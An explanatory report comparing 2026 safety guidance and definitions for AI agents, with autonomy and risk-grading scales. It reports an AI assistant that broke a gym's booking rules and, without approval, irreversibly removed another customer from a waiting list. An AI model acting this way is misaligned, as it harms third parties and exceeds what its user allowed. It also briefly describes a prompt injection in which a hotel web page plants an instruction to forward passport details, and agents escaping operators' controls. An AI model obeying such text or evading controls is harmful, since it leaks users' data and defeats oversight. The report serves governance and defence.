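# How safety guidance for AI agents covers general-purpose, specialist and multi-agent systems

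## What AI agents are made of and what kinds of guidance exist

An AI agent is a software system that chooses and carries out several steps towards a goal with some independence. Official guidance deals mainly with agents that run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. A chatbot gives its answer to a person, who decides what to do with it, while an agent can act on its own answer by sending an email, changing a database record or making a payment. The wider term "agentic AI system" covers one or more agents together with their tools, memory and controls.

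Companies already use agents to write code, answer customers and automate office work, so an agent's mistakes can affect bank accounts, customer files and other people's computers. During 2026, public bodies in Singapore, Spain, Australia, the United States and elsewhere published safety guidance for organisations that build or use agents. These bodies disagree on what counts as an agent, so one document may cover a system that another does not.

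### The parts of an agent

*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) uses travel planning to distinguish agents from generative AI, the broader family of systems that produce text, images or code on request. Generative AI can suggest an itinerary, but the traveller has to book it. An agent can draw up the itinerary, book it and check that it does not clash with other appointments. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), breaks an agent down into eight parts. An agent asked to arrange a trip to a two-day conference in Lisbon for under 900 euros would use all eight.

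The model, here an LLM, is the central component, and IMDA compares it to a brain. It receives the traveller's request, along with whatever else the system supplies, and produces text. That text can be a reply, a plan, or a request to use other software, but the model cannot reserve a seat on its own.

The instructions are ordinary sentences that set out the agent's role and limits. The developer of a travel agent might write that it should prefer refundable fares and never book for anyone except the account holder. The model usually receives this text, called the "system prompt", before anything from the traveller.

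Memory holds information for later use. Short-term memory might contain the flights the agent has already ruled out during the current task, while long-term memory might contain a seat preference from last year's trip. Some agents also look things up in outside documents, such as an employer's travel policy.

In planning, the model breaks the goal into smaller ones: read the calendar, search for flights, compare hotels, reserve, pay. An agent rarely works through such a list just once from top to bottom. The *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government*, from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), describes a cycle of perceiving, reasoning and acting, in which the outcome of each action informs the next decision. If the cheapest flight sells out while the agent is comparing hotels, the agent has to change its plan in the next cycle. Plans can also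 go wrong when nothing outside has changed. IMDA warns of plans that cannot achieve the task, contradict what the user meant or drift away from an earlier plan. An itinerary that lands in Lisbon after the conference has opened would be an example.

Tools connect the agent to other software, in this case a calendar, an airline's booking service and a payment service. The model writes out which tool to use and with what details, and conventional software carries out the request. The model can make errors here too, such as naming a tool that does not exist, picking the wrong one, or picking the right one but filling in the wrong date. Tools also bring outside text into the system. A hotel's web page could contain a hidden instruction to forward the traveller's passport details, and the agent might follow it as if the traveller had written it. Security specialists call this prompt injection,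 and the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) lists web search as one way it can happen.

Protocols are shared formats for communication between systems. The AI company Anthropic developed the Model Context Protocol for exchanges between agents and tools, and Google developed the Agent2Agent Protocol for exchanges between agents. OpenAI, Google and Alipay have since published protocols for purchases. The law firm Freshfields points out in *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR* that protocols make it easier to combine systems but also create more places where personal data can be read, shared or altered.

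IMDA added the last two parts, controls and logs, to its list in the May 2026 version of the framework. Controls include access controls, which might let the agent read the calendar but not delete anything in it. They also include guardrails, which check the agent's behaviour before, during or after an action and might stop a payment that does not match the traveller's request. A human approval step, another control, might require the traveller to confirm any non-refundable fare. Logs record what the agent did and decided, so that people can later work out why it booked a flight to the wrong airport.

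An instruction to a model is different from a control on what it can do. A model may fail to follow the instruction "Spend no more than 900 euros" in its input, but a payment card with a 900-euro limit works whatever text the model produces. In a case study of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA similarly prefers approval steps that the system enforces to safeguards in the prompt, which an agent may bypass or "forget".

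### The model and the system around it

The model is only one of the eight parts. The other seven belong to the system a developer builds around it, and engineers often call that system's software the harness. Two companies can license the same LLM and sell very different products. One might only suggest flights, and the other might hold the customer's card details and buy tickets overnight.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that AI agents inherit the vulnerabilities of the LLM at their core, including prompt injection. Other weaknesses arise in the surrounding system, and a better model would not remove them. One of the centre's examples is a calendar bot that can access everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

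A case from August 2026 shows what the surrounding system adds. ABC News reported that an AI assistant had made changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), the assistant also took another customer off a waiting list, which its user had not explicitly approved and the assistant could not undo. A chatbot might have suggested this, but removing the customer required access to the booking system.

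With this kind of access, an agent can also turn a short request into a long series of actions. Freshfields describes a user telling an agent to reschedule all client meetings affected by a new travel policy. The agent can then search calendars, query several systems and message clients, all of which involve personal data, without a human making a decision at any step.

The distinction also affects who is responsible for what, because different organisations often control different layers. A model developer trains the LLM, another company may build the travel agent, and an employer may then offer it to staff. The employer can decide which calendars the agent may open, but it usually has no say in how the developer trained the model. Guidance for model developers therefore covers different work from guidance for employers, even where both concern the same product.

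### Three labels that answer different questions

The terms "general-purpose", "specialist" and "multi-agent" describe different aspects of a product: what kind of model it runs on, how wide its task is, and how many agents take part. More than one term can therefore apply to the same product.

An AI agent may run on a general-purpose model, which people can use for many tasks, or on something narrower. Most LLMs are general-purpose. The DTA also mentions models that do a single job, such as recognising printed text or spotting anomalies in data, and IMDA points out that some software agents use no LLM and follow fixed rules.

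Whether an agent is general-purpose or specialist depends on the range of tasks it is offered for. OpenClaw is general-purpose, since its users have it compile research, handle customer enquiries and debug code. So is a computer-use agent, which operates a computer and browser by clicking, scrolling and typing, much as a person would. The automation company Dayos built a specialist agent to handle its own internal IT requests. The term "general-purpose" can describe either a model or an agent, and it often applies to one but not the other, since a developer can build a specialist agent on a general-purpose model by narrowing its instructions and tools.

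A developer might divide the Lisbon trip between a flight agent and a hotel agent, with a supervisor agent to assign the work and combine the results. The agents can then specialise and work in parallel, and the developer can give each one only the permissions it needs. Documents use different names for these roles. In IMDA's description, a supervisor agent coordinates the specialised agents and calls on them as tools. In the DTA's, a "planner" divides up the goal, and a "supervisor" is an agent that monitors progress and pauses the work for approvals. Some systems can also create additional agents for a subtask while they run. The agents can have different owners too. The traveller's agent might deal with the airline's agent, whose inner workings the traveller's side cannot inspect.

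One product can fall into the general-purpose, specialist and multi-agent categories at once. In a legal research service, for example, one agent might search case law, another draft a memo and a third check the citations, all running on the same LLM from an outside developer. The service is built on a general-purpose model, does specialist work and is a multi-agent system. Rules for general-purpose models, professional rules for lawyers and guidance on agents that pass work to one another could all be relevant, and complying with one set would not ensure compliance with the others.

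### Laws, standards, guidance and research

Documents on agent safety also differ in how binding they are. A law binds whoever falls within its scope, and courts or public authorities can enforce it. The EU AI Act, the main example here, distinguishes between a provider, which develops an AI system or has it developed and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and a deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. Raji and Bashir note that existing privacy laws, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), still apply to AI tools that handle personal data. An AI agent that books travel and stores a passport number is one such tool.

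A technical standard sets out requirements in enough detail to check whether a product or organisation meets them. Standards are usually voluntary unless a law, contract or customer requires them. One example is EN 304 223 from the European standards body ETSI, which, according to the magazine New Business, contains baseline cyber security requirements for AI systems, including agentic ones.

A document's title does not always show its legal force. The DTA calls its addendum a standard but also describes it as best practice guidance. It expects Australian Government agencies that explore, develop or use agentic AI to apply the addendum, and the first group of criteria opens with ["Agencies must"]. The addendum adds eight statements on agentic AI to an existing standard which, by Dundas Lawyers' count, has 42 statements and 148 criteria, some required and others only recommended. For a government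 agency, this comes close to an internal rule. A private company has no duty to follow it, except perhaps under a government contract that requires it.

Official voluntary guidance comes from a public body but creates no new legal duty. An example is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote together. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) announced it on 30 April and encouraged organisations to adopt its measures, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) followed on 1 May. Guidance from a regulator can carry more weight, because the same body may enforce the underlying law. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, is in that position. Its *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) introduces the data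 protection questions that agents raise, without judging whether any specific use is lawful.

Voluntary guidance may gain legal importance later. In October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and CISA published ten practices for handling incidents in which agents under training or evaluation escape their operators' controls. The practices are voluntary and expressly not legal guidance, but in the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the lawyer Frances Green expects them to become a standard for judging whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably. Her article wrongly presents the October document as the first government effort on the risks of agentic AI, although the NSA and CISA had co-written the joint guidance in the spring. The document's title uses the term "super intelligence" because a recent executive order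 told US agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

Research frameworks have no official force, and their influence depends on whether others find them convincing. Public bodies do borrow from them. IMDA, for example, took its scale of human involvement from work at Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute. The academic literature still contains few empirical studies. Raji and Bashir found 21 peer-reviewed articles on the governance of agentic AI from 2020 to 2025, and they classify only one as empirical; the rest are largely conceptual, legal and technical proposals. They excluded 33 other papers and reports that were not peer-reviewed, so the count understates how much research exists.

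Raji and Bashir knew of only one formal governance framework specifically for agentic AI, the first version of Singapore's, published on 22 January 2026. Everything in the table below is newer, except the EU AI Act, which covers AI much more broadly.

| Document | Issuer | Date | Addressee | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Union | 2024 | Mainly providers and deployers | Binding law |
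| *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*, version 1.1 | AEPD | February 2026 | Organisations that process personal data | Regulator's guidelines |
| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | Australian Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies | 30 April 2026 | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | Voluntary |
| *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, version 1.5 | IMDA | 20 May 2026, updated 5 June | Organisations that plan to deploy agents | Best-practice guidance |
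| *Agentic AI addendum* | DTA | 4 June 2026 | Australian Government agencies | Government standard that agencies are expected to apply |
| *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* | NIST, NSA and CISA | 16 October 2026 | Mainly organisations that train or evaluate agents | Voluntary |

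## How competing definitions decide which systems are covered

Public bodies define an AI agent using different combinations of six conditions: the kind of model, the ability to act, planning over several steps, independence from people, lasting memory and the number of agents. IMDA acknowledges in its framework that there is no consensus on what defines an agent. *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), a comparison for the French data protection authority CNIL, points to around ten proposed definitions in a single international report.

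### The conditions in each definition

The term "agent" is older than the LLM. Darous's early examples include robotic vacuum cleaners, computer game characters and Shakey, a robot from the 1960s. ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI terminology, uses the word in this older sense, for any automated entity that senses and responds to its surroundings and acts to reach its goals, whatever kind of model it uses.

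Several newer documents concentrate on language models. IMDA focuses on agents that run on generative AI models. The joint guidance that six cyber security agencies issued in April 2026 also deals mainly with LLM-based systems. Its Canadian edition, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), defines an agentic system as one or more agents that "fundamentally rely" on an LLM to interpret their surroundings, make decisions and act.

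The AEPD defines an AI agent as an AI system that uses language models to meet a goal. This definition excludes agents without a language model but, read literally, covers a program that only summarises letters, because it doesn't require the system to act, plan or work independently. Darous reports that the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) calls almost any software that carries out tasks with some autonomy an agent, but uses "agentic AI" for LLMs and similar large models that developers have connected to tools.

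Definitions also differ on what counts as an action. IMDA gives searching the web and creating files as examples. Darous puts more weight on the ability to change something outside the system, such as a file or a third-party application, which a search that only collects information does not do. The European Commission's position is somewhere in between. Its answers to common questions, which Darous quotes, refer to actions that "may interact with or influence" an agent's environment, and a web search interacts with a website even if it doesn't change the site.

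Definitions usually treat planning and independence as matters of degree. IMDA says agents "usually" have "some degree" of independent planning, decision-making and action-taking over multiple steps. It added decision-making in version 1.5; the January wording quoted by Raji and Bashir mentioned only planning and action-taking. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and its partners expect more, describing agentic systems as creating long-term plans, pursuing underspecified objectives and running without continuous human intervention.

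In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, asked developers, deployers and security researchers how to secure AI agent systems. *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026), the American National Standards Institute's summary of the request, describes these systems as perceiving their environment, making decisions and acting towards specific goals without constant human intervention. The summary sets no condition about planning, memory or the kind of model. Neither the American body nor the others say how many steps count as planning, or how often a person can step in before an agent is no longer independent.

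Lasting memory is a requirement mainly in the *TechSonar Report 2025-2026* (2025), an annual report on emerging technologies from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. In its definition, agentic AI has "persistent memory", which spans several tasks and remains after the system has reached a goal. IMDA treats memory as something developers sometimes add. The DTA expects an agent to maintain or update an "internal state", which could be just a list of the steps it has finished in the current job. An agent that deletes its notes after every task could therefore meet the DTA's condition but not the EDPS's.

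The EDPS also reserves the term "agentic AI" for systems that coordinate several agents. It calls a single system that uses tools to achieve simple goals an "AI agent".

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) makes a similar distinction in *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, a working paper published on 13 February 2026, according to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*. The paper identifies the features that existing definitions mention most often and compares them with the OECD's general definition of an AI system. Inria's *Agentic AI* (2026), a policy paper from France's national institute for digital research, quotes the results: an AI agent perceives and acts on its environment with a degree of autonomy, uses tools as needed and adapts to changing circumstances, while agentic AI consists of several coordinated agents that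 divide tasks, collaborate and pursue complex objectives over extended periods.

The DTA's definitions are less consistent. It defines agentic AI as a class of "co-ordinated AI agents or AI systems", but later describes it as a software layer that coordinates "one or more agents". It also defines a single agent as one that selects and carries out actions, yet writes that many agents stop at predictions or recommendations.

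Definitions of agentic AI differ on whether a system must have more than one agent. Inria concludes that all the definitions it collected have multi-agent collaboration in common, but two of the four sources it quotes do not mention more than one agent. Darous likewise sees general agreement among French and European institutions that agentic AI is a multi-agent system, but quotes the Spanish authority's description of a system with "one or more agents". Singapore and the six cyber security agencies also accept a single agent.

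| Definition | Kind of model | Acts | Plans several steps | Independence | Lasting memory | Number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA, agentic AI | Generative (the framework's focus) | Yes | Usually | Some degree | Optional | One or more |
| EDPS, agentic AI | Not stated | Yes | Yes | Limited human interaction | Yes | Several |
| Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and partners, agentic AI | LLM | Yes | Yes, long-term | No continuous intervention | Memory is a component; duration not stated | One or more |
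| US request as summarised by ANSI, AI agent system | Not stated | Yes | Not stated | No constant intervention | Not stated | Not stated |
| OECD, AI agent | Not stated | Yes | Not stated | A degree | Not stated | One |
| OECD, agentic AI | Not stated | Yes | Yes | Autonomous over extended periods | Not stated | Several |
| DTA, agentic AI | Mainly language and multimodal models | Yes | Yes | Varies, with human oversight | Internal state; duration not stated | Inconsistent |

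### Six systems under seven definitions

Six examples show where these differences matter:

- A chatbot decides when to search the web and answers from what it finds. It cannot change anything outside the conversation.
- In an invoice workflow, an LLM reads the supplier's name and the amount from each invoice. Conventional software then checks them against an order and schedules the payment, always in the same sequence.
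- A coding agent edits files and runs tests until they pass. It works alone and keeps nothing in memory after the task.
- A trading program buys and sells shares when prices meet fixed rules. It uses no language model and needs no approval for each trade.
- A supervisor agent divides long research projects among specialist agents and remembers earlier projects.
- A buyer's agent and a seller's agent, each run by a different company on an LLM, exchange offers on price and delivery.

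The EDPS has commented directly on code generation, but the other marks are interpretations of each body's wording. They show only whether a system fits the definition, and the guidance may apply more narrowly. The Australian addendum, for example, applies only to government agencies.

| System | IMDA | EDPS, agentic AI | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and partners | US request, per ANSI | OECD, AI agent | OECD, agentic AI | DTA, agentic AI |
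|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with web search | Unclear | Out | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Out | Out |
| Fixed invoice workflow | Out | Out | Out | Unclear | Out | Out | Out |
| Coding agent | In | Out | In | In | In | Out | Unclear |
| Rule-based trading program | Out | Out | Out | Unclear | Unclear | Out | Unclear |
| Supervisor with specialists | In | In | In | In | In | In | In |
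| Two firms' agents negotiating | In | Unclear | In | In | In | Unclear | In |

Only the supervisor and its specialists fall within every definition. The EDPS gives the example of a similar system in which one agent examines medical images, another retrieves patient records, a third suggests diagnoses and a fourth coordinates the work.

The definitions differ most on coding agents. These agents plan, use tools and change files, which is enough to meet the definitions used by Singapore and the cyber security agencies. In November 2025, the EDPS wrote that most practical applications were individual agents for tasks such as code generation, working in controlled environments under significant human oversight, and concluded that these "cannot be considered Agentic AI". The foreword to the same report describes agentic AI more broadly, as systems that make decisions and act without constant human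 intervention, and does not mention a minimum number of agents.

The choice of definition also affects estimates of how common agentic AI is. The EDPS wrote that nobody had yet implemented genuinely autonomous systems for complex business processes. Seven months later, in June 2026, Inria published a survey of 30 companies in G7 countries, which found that 34.5% of respondents had agentic systems in production. The technology advanced in that time, but a company that counts a single coding agent will also report more agentic AI than one that counts only coordinated groups of agents.

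Whether the chatbot is covered depends on whether a web search counts as an action and whether the search is part of a longer plan. A chatbot that looks up one fact barely plans, but one that breaks a question into parts, runs ten searches and revises its approach along the way is much closer to IMDA's description. The DTA contrasts agentic AI with systems that stop at a recommendation, which probably excludes both chatbots. Product names are not a reliable guide to coverage, since Darous notes that people use "conversational agent" for both simple chatbots and systems that operate other applications.

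In the invoice workflow, the language model reads documents but does not decide what happens next. Most definitions therefore exclude the workflow, although the AEPD's short definition, read literally, would include it. A small design change could bring it under the other definitions too. If the developer let the model choose whether to email the supplier, search for a missing document or correct the record when an invoice did not match an order, the workflow would contain an agent, even though the rest of the software stayed the same.

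The trading program has more direct power over money than the chatbot, but most of the newer definitions exclude it because it has no language model or makes no plans of its own. It still counts as an agent under ISO/IEC 22989. It may also count under the DTA's definition, which does not require an LLM. The DTA describes reasoning as checking inputs against goals, constraints and policies, which could include applying fixed trading rules.

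The two negotiating agents can be treated as separate systems or as one. Each agent on its own fits the definitions that accept a single agent. The pair is harder to place under the EDPS and OECD definitions of agentic AI, which involve coordination, because nobody coordinates both agents and each company wants a different price. The older research term "multi-agent system" fits the pair better, since Inria notes that this research covers agents that compete as well as agents that cooperate. The DTA comes closest to mentioning the case directly, writing that agentic systems may negotiate with other agents and organisations.

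### Osmond and Jego's four errors

Osmond and Jego, two postgraduate researchers, argue in *Mind the Gap* (2026) that official definitions misdescribe the technology and so direct rules at the wrong things. In March 2026 they examined eleven texts, including the EU AI Act, NIST's general framework for AI risk, and guidance from New Zealand and New South Wales, but also an academic working paper and a press release from the Bank of Singapore.

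They assessed these texts against their own definition, assembled from the documentation of six developers: Anthropic, Google Cloud, OpenAI, Microsoft, C3.ai and Meta. They define an agentic AI system as one that pursues goals by perceiving its context, planning, and carrying out multi-step actions through tools, external systems and other agents. Under this definition, the system needs minimal human intervention once someone has set its objectives, adapts to human feedback, and operates within instructions and guardrails.

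The error Osmond and Jego find most often is anthropomorphism, describing software as if it were a person. New South Wales, for instance, writes that agents "perceive, plan, reason, decide, learn and act". Osmond and Jego object that an LLM predicts text, and conventional software turns some of that text into actions. They fear that regulators will try to govern the model's supposed judgement and neglect what the developer has allowed it to do. The concern is reasonable, but the vocabulary does not always have this effect. IMDA calls the model a brain, yet it defines an agent's action-space by its tools and permissions. Osmond and Jego's own definition also includes "perceiving" and "planning", and it is difficult to describe an agent briefly without such words.

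A second error, "architectural conflation", is treating the number of agents as the source of agency. Osmond and Jego find it in the EDPS report and in a 2025 European Commission report on the agentic AI landscape, which defines agentic AI as a multi-agent system. They argue that a single LLM with permission to run code and change a live database could do considerable damage, while several models that only exchange messages might do very little.

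This is their strongest point about risk, but it does not prove that the EDPS made a technical mistake, because developers and some academics use "agentic" differently. Developers such as Anthropic and Google Cloud call a single agent agentic. Inria, however, quotes researchers from Cornell University and the University of the Peloponnese who distinguish agentic AI from AI agents partly by multi-agent collaboration, and the EDPS recommends their paper as further reading. The EDPS's choice of definition becomes a problem only if readers assume that systems it doesn't call agentic aren't risky.

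The researchers also reject the idea, found in the EU AI Act and NIST's framework, that autonomy comes in levels. They see the decisive change as the addition of a loop that sends the result of each tool request back to the model until the task ends. A chatbot that answers only once has no such loop, however advanced its model is.

That definition helps distinguish an agent from a simple chatbot, but it does little to distinguish one agent from another. Two coding agents can run the same loop while one pauses for approval before every change and the other publishes its work overnight. It is reasonable to call the second more autonomous, and Osmond and Jego's reference to "minimal" human intervention also implies a matter of degree.

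Their last category concerns learning and memory. Deployed agents normally run on a model whose weights (internal settings) no longer change. When an agent appears to remember a customer, other software has usually retrieved stored text and added it to the model's input. Osmond and Jego warn that regulators who call this learning may demand a new assessment of a system that "has not changed at all".

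The technical description is correct for most deployed agents, but the conclusion goes too far. Stored text, such as a false instruction or an outdated customer address, can change what an agent does next. For a data protection authority, that text is more important than the weights. The EDPS warns that lasting memory can help build detailed profiles of people and make it difficult to give them access to their data or erase it, and these risks exist whether or not the model learns in the technical sense.

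The survey has other weaknesses. Osmond and Jego examined Singapore's general AI framework of 2020, even though the country had released its framework for agentic AI more than two months before the date of their article. Their criticism that Singapore does not explicitly define agentic AI therefore does not apply to the newer framework. They also attribute the errors to a lack of engineers among the drafters, but cite no records of who took part.

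They also contradict themselves about instructions. In response to the ICO, they write that the system prompt and available tools strictly limit an agent's purpose, but when they discuss a proposal for AI that obeys treaties, they reject prompt-based limits as "merely advanced prompt engineering". The second view is more consistent with IMDA's warning that an agent may bypass safeguards in its prompt.

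### Whether narrow definitions exempt single agents

The most serious accusation in the survey is that regulators have created a "*de facto* safe harbour" for single agents. Osmond and Jego argue that regulators define agentic AI as "Level 4 or 5" systems and so leave out "Level 3" agents, which use one model to plan and carry out several steps without lasting memory. None of the definitions they quote uses these numbers, and the argument fits poorly with their own rejection of levels. The accusation can still be tested without levels, by checking what happens to the coding agent when a document excludes it.

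Falling outside a definition does not protect a company from liability the way a legal safe harbour normally protects a party that meets its conditions. Only two of the eleven texts, the EDPS report and the Commission's landscape report, use definitions that require several agents, and neither creates duties. The EDPS report forecasts technologies that may matter in the coming years, so a company whose coding agent falls outside its definition still has the same legal obligations.

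Osmond and Jego explain that the EU AI Act has no separate definition of agentic AI and treats such systems as AI systems, so a coding agent is not exempt just because it works alone. If it handles customer records, data protection law applies too. Darous also concludes that general European rules cover agents, but adds that organisations need to change how they apply those rules because agents have lasting memory and can act for users.

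The claim is stronger where a document adds requirements specifically for agentic AI, and the Australian addendum is the clearest example. A government agency that uses one agent to update benefit records might rely on the phrase "co-ordinated AI agents" to decide that the addendum does not apply, and so omit the additional approval points and monitoring. The reference to "one or more agents" supports the opposite reading, that the addendum covers a single agent.

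Even on the narrow reading, the agency would still have requirements to meet. The DTA states that its general AI technical standard still applies and that some of the addendum's criteria, such as those on memory management, may also suit AI that is not agentic. But the additional controls that deal most directly with an agent's actions would not apply.

A private company could create the same gap by copying a narrow definition into its internal policy. Its security team might then review groups of agents but overlook a single agent with access to the payment system. Osmond and Jego are right that the single agent can be more dangerous. They separately argue that general AI rules fit agents poorly because developers cannot foresee every step. If so, the coding agent could fall under the law and still receive too little attention. A broader definition of "agentic" would not correct this, because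 the fault would be in the general rules.

### The case for narrow and broad definitions

A narrow definition makes it clearer what organisations have to do. A document that covers only LLM-based agents that use tools can give precise advice on prompts, permissions and tool errors. It can also spare organisations with simpler systems unnecessary work. The invoice workflow needs accurate data and a secure payment process, but it would gain little from rules on agents that change their own plans.

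A term for groups of agents is also useful. Inria argues that agentic AI creates problems beyond those of each individual agent, for example when a mistake spreads from one agent to another and nobody can tell where it began. Guidance on that problem has to identify the systems in which it can occur. Having a separate term does no harm as long as single agents have suitable guidance of their own.

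Narrow definitions are easier to avoid than broad ones. A developer might avoid a definition that requires lasting memory by deleting an agent's memory after each task, or one that requires several agents by giving a single agent all the tools that would otherwise have been divided among three. Combining the agents could make the product more dangerous, because one agent would then hold every permission.

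They also become outdated more quickly. In November 2025, the EDPS gave code generation as an example of work by individual agents. Three months later, OpenAI announced a desktop version of its coding product Codex, which Darous expects to coordinate several specialised agents. An update like this could bring a coding product under a definition that had excluded it, even if customers still used it for the same work. A definition based on language models could have a similar problem if developers adopted another kind of model for the same tasks.

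A broad definition is less affected by such changes. The ICO's description of an agent does not depend on a particular model, so it would still apply if the technology changed. But it also covers a great deal of ordinary software. If every system it covered needed the same approvals and monitoring, organisations would spend time on programs that can do little harm, and might have less left for those that can move money or delete records.

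Inria treats the boundaries between traditional software, AI agents and agentic AI as "analytical reference points rather than strict classifications", because many real systems combine features of all three. A document can define agents broadly and then set lighter or stricter requirements according to what each agent can do. An agent that can only read a customer database would need fewer controls than one that can change it, even if both run on the same model and meet the same definition.

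## Grading agents by autonomy and possible harm

Matching precautions to what each agent can do requires a way to grade agents. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) argue that without grades, very different agents may have to meet the same standards. That would burden harmless systems and leave dangerous ones with too little oversight.

Proposals for grading agents differ in what they measure. Some focus on what an agent can do or how much it decides for itself, others on how capable it is or how much damage a mistake would cause.

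### What an agent can do and how freely it decides

IMDA separates an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of actions the agent can take, which depends on its tools and permissions. It is small if the agent works only in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems. It is larger if the agent can reach the organisation's own databases or outside services, and larger still if it can change data as well as read it. A computer-use agent has an especially large action-space because it is not limited to tools built for specific actions.

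Autonomy is how far the agent can decide for itself how to reach a goal. An agent that has to follow a detailed procedure has less autonomy than one whose instructions tell it to use its own judgement. It also has less if a person must approve each action. IMDA illustrates the two measures with four versions of a software engineering agent:

| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
|---|---|---|
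| **Less autonomy** | Can list the files in a directory but needs approval to read one; cannot change files or use the web | Can browse the web and read and change files, but only with approval at each step, under a fixed procedure, or both |
| **More autonomy** | Can search and read any file to diagnose a fault; cannot change files or reach external systems | Can browse the web, write code, run tests and release new features and fixes independently |

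The agent that reads any file might misdiagnose a fault, but it cannot break the program. The one that changes files with approval could break it, although a person has a chance to stop each step. An organisation worried about the most powerful version can therefore remove its permission to release code, or require approval instead.

IMDA treats risk as a combination of a harm's severity and likelihood, and lists factors for each. Severity depends on how much error the agent's field can tolerate, whether the agent has access to sensitive data or external systems, the range of actions it can take, and whether those actions can be reversed. For example, an agent can move a meeting it booked for the wrong day, but it can't unsend an email to a customer.

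The likelihood of harm rises with the agent's autonomy and with the complexity of its task and of the whole system, including the number of agents. It also rises if an outside company provides the agent and the organisation cannot see how the agent works. External systems add to both the severity and the likelihood of harm, because an agent can leak data to them and they can expose it to prompt injection.

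IMDA gives these factors no weights or thresholds, so two organisations could assess the same agent and reach different conclusions. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) offers a more exact method, in which users score an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as reversibility, data sensitivity and authority to act. A single 3 puts the agent in the high-risk tier, so an agent that makes irreversible payments is high-risk even if its other eleven scores are low.

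This rule is cautious, but it puts some fairly harmless agents in the top tier. Long-term memory alone scores a 3, so an assistant that reads public web pages and remembers its user's favourite airline would be rated high-risk. Liu and colleagues also calculate an average score to separate low-risk from medium-risk agents, but under their published rules the average never changes the result. An agent with only 1s is low-risk, and an agent with at least one 2 and no 3s is medium-risk, whatever the average.

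### Measuring autonomy

The Knight First Amendment Institute scale that IMDA adapted is the work of Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. Their five levels describe the user's role. To show the difference, they imagine one agent, with the same model and tools throughout, helping with a report on the use of generative AI in the United States:

- **Level 1, operator:** The user plans and directs the work. The agent suggests search terms and summarises articles on request.
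- **Level 2, collaborator:** The user and the agent plan together and divide the tasks. The user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time.
- **Level 3, consultant:** The agent leads and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences. The user can request changes but may be unable to take control directly.
- **Level 4, approver:** The agent turns to the user only when it cannot continue alone, for example because it needs a password or approval for an important action.
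- **Level 5, observer:** The agent makes every decision. The user can read its activity logs and switch it off in an emergency.

IMDA's version has four levels, with none for the consultant.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from an agent's capabilities. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision would be more autonomous than one that has many powerful tools but keeps stopping to ask for feedback. They also count other AI agents as possible users, which is a drawback in a safety scale because an agent at level 1 might take all its orders from another agent, with no person involved.

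One proposed way to find an agent's level is an "assisted evaluation". Testers first run the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, they place it at level 5. If not, a user gives approvals, as at level 4, then feedback, as at level 3, and so on until the agent succeeds. The agent's level is the one at which it succeeds with the least user involvement.

This test could be misleading, because it measures how much help an agent needs to succeed. An agent that acts without asking but fails most of its tasks would receive a low autonomy level, even though its unsupervised mistakes could do serious damage. A record of what the agent did without asking would be better evidence of how its developer designed it to operate.

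*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, compares four other scales. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, adapted from the levels used for self-driving cars, is based on which tasks a system can do alone. Morris and colleagues' scale describes the AI's role, from tool to fully autonomous agent. The OECD's scale is based on whether a person decides what to do, must approve the system's actions, can stop them or has no part in them. Feng and colleagues' scale describes the user's role.

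The same level number can therefore mean different things on different scales, so a rule for "level 3 agents" is unclear unless it names the scale. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, a level 3 system does most tasks alone but needs a person for critical decisions, while on Morris and colleagues' scale it is an equal partner. A coding agent that could finish a project alone but must ask before every change might rank high on a scale of what it can do and low on a scale of what its developer allows.

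### Measuring effects and capabilities

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade agents on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, each on a scale from 0 to 5.

Efficacy is an agent's ability to perceive and change its surroundings. It depends on how much control the agent has and on whether its environment is simulated, "mediated" or physical. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people. An agent that can only observe scores 0. One with limited control over a simulation scores 1, and each step up in control, or from simulated to mediated to physical, adds a point. Limited control over physical objects therefore scores 3, the same as complete control over a simulation.

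Goal complexity ranges from one simple aim to many smaller aims that the agent has to balance and prioritize. At the highest level, the agent can set its own goals. One source of evidence for goal complexity is the length of the tasks a system can reliably complete, compared with the effort a person would need. Generality is the range of tasks a system can do, from a single game to every kind of human mental work, so it has to be tested in several fields.

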